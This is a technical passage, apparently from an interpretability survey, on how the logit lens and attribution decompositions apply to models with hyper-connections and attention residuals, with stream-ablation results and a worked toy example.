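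Other models may organize their streams differently. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026), Alimaskina and colleagues also found mixers close to the identity in models of 120 and 360 million parameters, but a single stream held most of the signal and the interpretable features. Zhao and colleagues note that Tencent's Hy4-preview fixes the mixers at the identity, so the weights in its decomposition involve no product of matrices, however the streams are merged.

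### Reading and removing single streams

The logit lens can also read each stream separately, by applying the final normalization and W_U to one row of X_l. This shows what the model would output if that stream alone reached the end unchanged. This assumption is more reasonable in DeepSeek-V4-Flash after layer 22 than before it. The reading can still mislead in models like the one Zhu and colleagues studied, where a token might rank high in one stream only because a second stream holds the negative of the same vector.

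Oldenburg and colleagues tried the per-stream lens on OLMo 2 1B. They froze the original model, split its stream into four and trained only the weights that connect the streams. When the model was confident about a completion, the streams gave similar readings. They then disabled the weights of one stream at a time and measured the change in the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, on prompts that included the name task and questions about capitals. Which stream mattered most depended on the prompt, with little sign of one dominant stream. Since the streams began as copies of the state that the frozen layers were trained to use, their similarity is weak evidence about models trained with four streams from the start. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), for example, different streams have different training objectives,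 so some may not be meant to predict the next token.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model from scratch and tested whether similar streams do the same job. They replaced two streams at one layer with zeros, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage disappeared:

recovery = 1 - KL with one stream restored / KL with both removed

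KL is the divergence from the model's normal output. The mixing matrices kept their values from the normal run, as they do in the decomposition. With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring stream 0 recovered 81 percent and restoring stream 2 recovered 75 percent, so either could largely replace the other. For streams 1 and 3, the figures were 67 and 82 percent, although their states were also fairly similar.

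Peng and colleagues conclude that similar states don't imply equal roles. The difference is moderate, and their description of stream 3 as compensating for stream 1 "but not vice versa" is too strong, because stream 1 alone recovers two thirds of the loss. The model was also weak, passing a knowledge check on only 65 of about 22,000 factual prompts, so they measured changes in the whole output distribution instead of the logits of correct answers. For attribution, the result means two streams with the same lens reading can still differ in how much later layers depend on them.

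### Attention residuals

Attention residuals replace the running total with a new mixture at every sublayer. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, proposed them in March 2026. The input to sublayer l at one token position is

h_l = α_(0→l) x_0 + α_(1→l) f_1 + … + α_(l-1→l) f_(l-1)

where the weights α are positive and add up to 1. Each sublayer has a learned vector w_l, and the weight on an earlier output is proportional to

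exp(w_l · RMSNorm(f_i))

This works like attention, except that it looks back over earlier sublayers instead of earlier tokens. The vector w_l stays the same for every input, but the outputs differ from token to token, so the weights do too. The output step forms one last mixture before the unembedding. Its weights take the place of c_i:

direct contribution of f_i = α_(i→out) W' f_i / s

The output step draws on each earlier output directly, so the decomposition contains no product of later matrices. The weights that other sublayers give to f_i affect what those sublayers compute, so they are part of f_i's indirect effect.

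Keeping every output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the Kimi Team also developed a block version. It adds up outputs in the usual way within a block and mixes only the block totals, the embedding and the unfinished total of the current block. Their largest model has 48 billion parameters and 54 sublayers in nine blocks of six, so the final mixture has ten weights per token. The model matched or beat a standard model with the same training on all 15 benchmarks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight sublayers. All components in a block share one final weight, so leaving out the weights doesn't change how components rank within a block but can change how they rank across blocks.

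Freezing these weights introduces an error similar to the one from freezing the scale. Suppose the toy model used attention residuals with its two layers as the sublayers, and the final weights were 0.2 for the embedding, 0.2 for layer 1 and 0.6 for layer 2. Before normalization, layer 1's output of (0, 6) contributes 0.2 × (-12) = -2.4 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and layer 2's output of (6, -6) contributes 0.6 × 24 = 14.4. Removing layer 2's output at frozen weights leaves a lead of -2.4. Replacing that output with zeros and recomputing the weights would still give it a weight, because exp(0) is 1. If the embedding and layer 1 also had scores of zero, all three weights would become one third, and the lead would be -4. A report of an ablation should therefore state whether the weights were recomputed or the output was removed from the list.

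### Why the state at a layer is no longer a partial sum

In a standard model, the final state contains x_l unchanged, plus what later layers add. With attention residuals, the final state contains the same earlier outputs as h_l but in different proportions. From one sublayer to the next, the input changes by

h_(l+1) - h_l = α_(l→l+1) f_l + sum over i < l of (α_(i→l+1) - α_(i→l)) f_i

The first term is the new output. The second changes the weights of everything before it, and it is generally not zero, because the weights must still add up to 1 after a new output joins. Suppose layer 2 in the example gave equal weights to the embedding and layer 1:

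| Source | Lead of "Paris" at full weight | Weight in layer 2's input | Weight at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1 | -12 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 | 24 | – | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | -6 | 12 |

The lead rises by 18 between the two states. Layer 2 accounts for 14.4 of this, and the other 3.6 comes from the lower weight on layer 1. Subtracting one lens reading from the next would credit all 18 to layer 2, and dividing both states by the same scale wouldn't correct the mistake.

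Another problem with reading h_l through the logit lens is that its weights are suited to the next sublayer, not to the model's output. In a 16-layer model, the Kimi Team found that feedforward layers relied more heavily on the most recent outputs, while attention layers drew on a wider range and gave more weight to the embedding. Readings taken before each sublayer could therefore alternate between two patterns even if the layers in between added little.

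A closer equivalent of the logit lens applies the output step's own mixture to the outputs available after sublayer l:

y_l = α_(0→out) x_0 + α_(1→out) f_1 + … + α_(l→out) f_l

Leaving out the later terms of a softmax multiplies the remaining weights by the same factor, and the final normalization removes that factor. Reading y_l at its own scale therefore gives exactly what the model would output if it stopped after sublayer l. At the frozen scale, the difference between two readings again equals the sum of the direct contributions made between them. In the block version, this holds exactly at the end of each block. Within a block, the unfinished total needs its own weight, which changes as more outputs are added.

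The model never computes y_l during a normal run, and training fits the output step's learned vector only to the complete list of outputs. Early readings could therefore fail even if the coordinates stay the same throughout the network, so they need the same checks against baselines and known intermediate answers as readings from a standard model.
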